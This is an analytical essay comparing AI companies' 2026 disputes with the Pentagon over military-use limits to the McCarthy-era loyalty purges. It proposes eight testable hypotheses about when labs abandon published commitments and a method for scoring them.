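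### Hiring from the military and intelligence services

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have recruited people from the national security services. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as secretary of the Army two months earlier, to advise governments and companies on using AI for national security. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University who sees the hire as part of a trend, told Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, that OpenAI hires senior officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and win more business from it. If he is right, OpenAI is gradually gaining staff whose work depends on military customers and who would argue against losing them. OpenAI says its aim is to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly.

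The other explanation is that the labs need protection from foreign spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to look for threats among its own employees, and it warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

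The two explanations fit different jobs, since Driscoll mostly works with customers and partners and Mahairas is responsible for security. We also can't tell from a government background how someone will act under pressure. Driscoll left the Pentagon after reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Anthropic had already set up its advisory council when it refused Hegseth's terms. The Institute for Advanced Study kept Oppenheimer as its director even though one of its trustees chaired the agency that had taken away his clearance.

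The security hires could matter more for the staff campaigns. Labs need to guard against espionage, but the tools that reveal an employee copying secrets could also reveal one collecting signatures. Google's staff found it harder to organize after the company closed its mailing lists. During the purges, CBS and Harvard used information gathered to find Communists when deciding whom to employ. There is no evidence that an AI lab has used its insider-risk program against employees who oppose its military contracts.

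## What can be predicted for AI labs, and where might the comparison mislead?

Explanations drawn from the loyalty purges can help predict what AI labs will do only if the two situations are alike in the relevant ways. Writers who have compared them disagree even about who corresponds to the accused.

In his newsletter, NonZero, the journalist Robert Wright asks whether "McCarthyism" is too strong a word for some attacks on critics of the AI industry. His example is Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group that gets funding from a super PAC supported by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. When Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online discussion between American AI safety advocates and Chinese experts, Leamer accused him of letting in people from organizations controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. Wright thinks such accusations, which people from AI companies help fund, benefit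 the industry by discouraging both regulation and international agreements. But he notes that Leamer has not tried to get anyone fired, and he doesn't expect anything like the Hollywood blacklists, because Americans fear China less than they feared the Soviet Union.

In an amicus brief, FIRE (2026) and four other groups put Anthropic in the position of the accused. They rely on *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, the 1943 ruling that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. The groups argue that Anthropic expresses its values through what it trains Claude to refuse, so demanding a more "patriotic" model compels speech. The analogy fits the punishment better than the contract, because Anthropic could decline to sell, while the children had to go to school.

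The philosopher Michael Gregory makes a broader comparison with authoritarian governments in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*. He argues that they often discredit a technology's protections, for example by calling them "woke", rather than censor the technology directly. This makes it politically damaging for a company to keep the protections. General Foods dropped Jean Muir in 1950 for a similar reason, since the accusation made her controversial whether or not it was true.

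### Beliefs and terms of sale

The purges punished people for their past or present beliefs, while the 2026 disputes began over a contract clause. A lab can delete a clause, but Wendell Furry could not undo having belonged to a Communist group in the 1930s. If the disputes were only about terms, a lab might sign for ordinary commercial reasons without accepting that refusal was disloyal. That would weaken any prediction based on whether a lab accepts its accuser's premise, which was the best predictor of how institutions behaved during the purges.

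Some evidence suggests that the dispute was about more than contract terms. The government later said in a court filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. In her order, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California took this as a concession that signing on February 27 would not have saved the company. She also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

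On the other hand, officials were still negotiating with Anthropic on the day it received the formal designation, and Lin thought they might well have made a quiet deal after punishing it in public. People don't usually negotiate with someone they believe is a traitor. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the contract term was the real reason for the designation.

Another problem with the comparison is that a lab is not in the same position as a university or film studio. In Ellen Schrecker's account of the purges, officials named a suspect and an employer then punished that person. In February 2026 the suspect was Anthropic itself, and the companies in the employer's position were the military contractors that Hegseth told to stop dealing with it. Private companies began moving away from Anthropic's tools within days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the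 Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis" and feared similar treatment.

The university and studio cases are better evidence about how contractors will treat a lab the government has condemned than about whether the lab will keep its red lines. The closest precedent for the lab is probably the unions that refused to sign the non-Communist affidavit, since their rivals also gained when they refused.

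### The government's right to choose its suppliers

Some of what happened in 2026 was ordinary business. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* points out that tanks and hand grenades don't come with ethical guardrails. The military can say what it needs, companies can decide whether to supply it, and the military can buy from whoever agrees. It argues that the dispute stopped being normal only when Hegseth threatened more than the loss of contracts. FIRE also accepts that the Pentagon generally has leeway in choosing contractors, but argues that even dropping a supplier is unlawful if the motive is retaliation.

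O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, says Anthropic wants to be treated as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it". On this view, a company that has made itself important to national defense has taken on duties that an ordinary supplier doesn't have. Wiblin, who defends Anthropic, thinks the charge that its refusal was anti-democratic sounds reasonable but is a mediocre argument. The charge is stronger than he thinks, but it becomes much weaker once the army can buy elsewhere.

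The American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, also published criticism of the punishment. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Calvert (2026) objected to officials' flimsy national security claims and their attacks on the company on social media.

The government's right to choose its suppliers weakens predictions based on a lab's dependence on it. A supplier that drops a limit because a customer dislikes it may just be doing business, and losing that customer is the normal result of refusing. Only threats that go beyond ending the customer's own purchases resemble the purges.

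Anthropic and the military also depended on each other. When Trump announced the ban, Claude was the only AI model operating inside the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* (2026). Gregory writes that a week after the Pentagon banned Claude, the military was still using it to choose targets in Iran. General Foods did not depend on Jean Muir in this way. The Atomic Energy Commission did depend on the Los Alamos physicists in 1954, but they kept working.

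### Labs that appeal to national security themselves

AI labs present themselves as defenders of the country's security, which most of the people accused in the 1950s did not. In its response to Hegseth, Anthropic said it had supported "American warfighters since June 2024" and had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. It also defended one of its red lines on military grounds, saying that unreliable autonomous weapons would endanger American troops.

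The AI industry may also seek a role in government surveillance. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying for AI companies and federal law enforcement to share more information about American citizens. The groups want the industry to be classed as critical infrastructure, and they are lobbying as public mistrust of labs and data centers grows. If they succeed, AI companies could receive such information, as employers did through the FBI's Responsibilities Program, and also supply it.

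Nearly every lab uses patriotic language, so it doesn't help predict which ones will give in. A narrower test would be whether a lab agrees that a supplier who refuses a lawful use has failed in its duty to the country. Anthropic often used patriotic language but never agreed to that.

### When officials want more caution

In February 2026 officials punished Anthropic for being too restrictive, and in June they took its newest models off the market for not being restrictive enough. According to Masnick (2026), the government put export controls, which restrict supply to foreigners, on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after their release. It did so after Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, reported that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic shut off access to both models. The government lifted the controls after the company added more safeguards,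 according to video coverage accompanying Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*.

Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes similar requests. Officials stopped Anthropic from giving more organizations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program, and told OpenAI to delay its 5.6 models. No law required the labs to comply. Leicht thinks they complied partly because they feared something worse and partly because their own products alarmed them. He expects Anthropic to resist this kind of control less than another leading lab would, because it takes security risks seriously and gets little sympathy from the libertarians who would normally oppose state control. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures.

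A lab that gives in to a demand like this may be keeping its safety commitments, so not every concession should count as a broken commitment. Dependence, rivals and slow courts should speed up compliance whichever way officials are pushing. Predictions about how long bans and principles last apply only when officials want them loosened.

In both demands on Anthropic, officials wanted the final say. If that is what they mainly care about, a lab's safety record may not protect it.

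### Eight hypotheses

The hypotheses below apply when a lab has published a commitment and officials want it loosened, with a contract, penalty or permit at stake. A lab counts as conceding on the day it accepts looser terms or stops applying the commitment. The evidence for most of the hypotheses is mixed, so each one needs an observation that would count against it.

1. Specific bans last longer than rules that weigh each case. A ban is specific if outsiders could tell that the lab had broken it without knowing how the lab weighed costs and benefits. Anthropic uses both kinds of rule. According to FIRE, it trains Claude to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm, but also to refuse to produce child exploitation material "under any circumstances". A year after officials first object, labs should still be applying more of their specific bans than of their weighing rules. The hypothesis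 is wrong if they drop specific bans just as often. Checking this will take some inside information, because a lab can change how it weighs cases without changing a word of its policy.

2. Rules last longer when only a slow, visible vote outside management can change them. The things to record are who votes, how much notice they must give and whether they publish the result. A rule that needs a public vote after 60 days' notice should outlast one that a chief executive can change overnight. It would count against the hypothesis if outside bodies loosened rules as readily as managers do. That is a real possibility, since the trustees of Rutgers and New York University were outside management too.

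3. The more of a lab's revenue, computing power or permits one government controls, the earlier the lab concedes. Researchers would estimate the share of each that the government could cut off and use the largest. Revenue has to include private customers whom officials could order to leave. If the least exposed labs concede as early as the most exposed ones, this is wrong.

4. Labs that accept that refusal is disloyal concede more later. The measure is whether executives have said, before any dispute, that a supplier owes the government every lawful use of its product. Statements made while conceding don't count, because they may only justify a decision already made, as at Rutgers. Labs whose executives have said this should concede more often over the next two years. The evidence against it would be that they refuse as often as the others do.

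5. A rival that is willing to sign speeds up concession. On the day of the demand, researchers would count the labs with comparable models that have signed or offered to. Gregory describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by dropping its limits whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept them. But a rival could also make refusal safer, because an official who can buy elsewhere has less need to punish anyone. If labs with willing rivals hold out as long as labs without them, the hypothesis fails.

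6. Staff change the outcome only when people who are hard to replace can credibly threaten to leave before the lab signs. Outside experts could list perhaps 20 such people at each lab in advance. The measure is how many of them tell management which contract term would make them resign. Several such threats should lead a lab to insist on binding limits or walk away, and petitions without them should achieve little. A petition that won binding limits by itself would count against this, as would a lab that signed despite several threats. Timing matters even more under the contract terms that Tech Policy Press' *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage* describes, which stop a company from withdrawing permission once the government has deployed its system.

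7. Courts help too late, so cash decides who can refuse. Dividing a lab's cash by what it would lose each month under the full penalty gives the number of months it can wait. A lab with $6 billion that would lose $500 million a month could wait a year. Labs that can wait longer than a typical court case should refuse more often. It would count against the hypothesis if labs with little cash refused just as often, particularly if quick court orders were what saved them.

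8. General principles survive in words after a lab stops applying them. Researchers would save each lab's published principles and its actual contract limits before a dispute, then compare both a year later. The principles should look much the same while the limits shrink. The hypothesis fails if labs usually delete the principle along with the limit, or keep both. Researchers also need to record what the words mean in practice, since Gregory thinks "safety" is shifting from protecting the public toward making AI systems controllable for the state.

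### Scoring Anthropic and Google

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and Google accepted similar terms in April. The table shows what each hypothesis would have predicted and whether it happened.

| Hypothesis | Anthropic: expected | Correct? | Google: expected | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific bans | Refuse | Yes | Sign | Yes |
| Outside vote | Sign | No | Sign | Yes |
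| Government control | Unclear | Unclear | Refuse or delay | No |
| Refusal as disloyalty | Refuse | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Willing rival | Sign | No | Sign | Yes |
| Staff who can leave | Unclear | Unclear | Sign | Yes |
| Courts and cash | Refuse | Yes | Refuse | No |
| Words without application | Keep the words, drop the limits | No | Keep the words, drop the limits | Yes |

That makes eight correct expectations, five wrong and three that can't be scored. Only the hypothesis about specific bans was right both times. Anthropic's military terms had named two forbidden uses from the start, while Google had deleted its list of forbidden uses in 2025. This success is only limited support for the hypothesis, because Anthropic's promise to pause training was also fairly specific, and the company loosened it in the same week.

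Neither company needed an outside vote to change its terms, and both had rivals that were willing to sign. These conditions cannot explain why the companies did opposite things, though they could still have influenced Google. When OpenAI announced its deal, Sam Altman also offered to broker a truce for the other labs, according to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*.

The government's leverage over Anthropic depends on what one counts. Its Defense Department agreement was small next to the billions in revenue it feared losing. jasmi.news points out that Hegseth's order, taken literally, would also have made Nvidia and Google stop dealing with Anthropic, although the law covers only defense contracts and procurement. A researcher who counted direct revenue would have expected Anthropic to refuse, while one who counted everything officials threatened would have expected it to give in quickly.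 Google was less exposed by either measure, since it earns most of its money from advertising and runs its own data centers, but it signed anyway.

Anthropic never accepted that refusing made it disloyal. Google is harder to score because it spoke warmly of working with the military but never said that companies that refuse are disloyal.

The hypothesis about staff fits Google well. The protest there drew many signatures but hardly any known resignations, and those came after the company had signed. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know whether its employees threatened to leave if it gave in. Gregory mentions that its head of safeguards research had resigned several weeks earlier, warning that "the world is in peril", but doesn't connect the resignation to the Pentagon. The 38 people from major AI companies who supported Anthropic in Lin's court did so only after it had refused. Tech Policy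 Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* quotes AI workers who wrote that today's systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting".

The record on courts is split. Lin blocked the government's main actions 17 days after Anthropic sued. In the other case, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government after 200 days. According to Bot Mutiny, the department had given its offices at most 180 days to remove Claude, so that period would have ended about three weeks before the ruling. Even a sympathetic judge may not provide quick relief. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who eventually dissented in Anthropic's favor, was also on the panel that declined to suspend the designation in April.

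Anthropic was private in February and had not published its accounts, so an outsider could only have guessed how long its cash would last. The government later cited reports of its revenue growth in April and June as proof that the designation had done little harm. Lin gave the reports little weight because her order was already protecting the company by then. Google had far more money and did not refuse. Having enough cash to refuse doesn't make a lab want to, so this hypothesis should probably apply only to labs that are already resisting.

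The last hypothesis closely fits Google's contract, which names uses to avoid but doesn't bind the Pentagon. It was wrong about Anthropic's red lines, which the company kept in practice. It fits the Responsible Scaling Policy somewhat better, because the policy kept its name but its promise became weaker.

### Why the scores prove little

Anyone writing these hypotheses in December 2026 already knows that Anthropic refused and Google signed, and could easily, without meaning to, choose conditions that fit those outcomes. The rule about specific bans might have looked much less promising if Google had kept its list and signed anyway. There is also no way to separate the effect of specific bans from the companies' other differences, such as their size, their age, and the fact that Anthropic's founders still run it.

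The two cases are not independent either. Google's executives saw the government punish Anthropic before they signed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have given Google a public ultimatum. By the strict definition, Google also had no company-wide ban on weapons work left to drop in April.

A much simpler rule, that every company would sign, would have been right for six of the seven companies known to have answered the Pentagon by early May. Only Anthropic refused its terms. The comparison is a little unfair because some of those companies had no relevant commitment, but any hypothesis worth keeping has to predict more accurately than that rule.

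### A fair test

A fair test would use future cases. Researchers could choose the labs and publish the eight measures before, say, July 2027, then include every later case in which officials asked one of those labs to change a published commitment and put something at stake for the lab.

Labs that give in quietly are the hardest cases to find. A list based on news reports would contain mostly public refusals and make labs look braver than they are. To reduce this bias, researchers should save each lab's policies every six months, whether or not there is a dispute, and request government contracts under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's lawsuit over OpenAI's contract files shows that such requests can work, but also that the files may not make clear what the lab agreed to.

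Two people should score each lab separately before the outcome is known. If they can't agree on whether a ban is specific, the measure isn't good enough. Simple agreement can mislead, because two people guessing at random will sometimes agree. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the scorers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree 80 percent of the time and chance alone would give 50 percent, kappa is 0.6, which is decent but leaves plenty of disagreement.

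Forecasts also need a probability, a deadline and a precise event. On March 2, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called the designation "a show of force that will not stick". By December, Lin had struck down the designation made under one law, and the D.C. Circuit had upheld the one made under another. Hegseth had not yet sent the formal letter when they wrote, so they could hardly have specified a law, but nobody can score the forecast cleanly without one. Rozenshtein also filed a brief supporting Anthropic later in March, and a forecaster with a side in the dispute should say so in advance. Morse's expectation that the full D.C. Circuit will rehear the case is easier to check, because the court will either rehear it or refuse.

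The Brier score grades forecasts like these by averaging, over all cases, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. An 80 percent forecast of signing scores 0.04 if the lab signs and 0.64 if it refuses, while a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. Giving each of the seven companies in 2026 a six-in-seven chance of signing would have scored about 0.12, though only someone who already knew the result could have chosen that number. A future test should use the share of labs that signed in earlier cases as its baseline forecast.

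The number of cases matters because there are eight hypotheses. Suppose that all eight were worthless and each had an even chance of being right in any case. With five cases, the chance that at least one of them would get every case right is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2^5}\right)^8 \approx 0.22$$

if the hypotheses are independent. With ten cases it falls below 1 percent. Ten is therefore a reasonable minimum, and labs answering the same demand in the same month should not count as entirely separate cases. There may not be ten such disputes in the next few years.

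Contractors could supply more cases. If the government designates another lab a supply chain risk, dozens of companies will have to decide whether to cut ties with it and whether to go beyond what the law requires. Their decision would also be closer to the one that universities and studios faced. Researchers could record in advance how much each contractor depends on the Defense Department and how easily it could replace the lab's model, then check six months later which contractors had stopped using the model in non-defense work.

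Government demands for more caution would help test whether government control makes labs concede early. If it does, the labs most exposed to that control should also be the quickest to add safeguards or delay a release when officials ask. If they are quick only to loosen their limits, the cause is probably something other than dependence, such as executives who already wanted to drop those limits.
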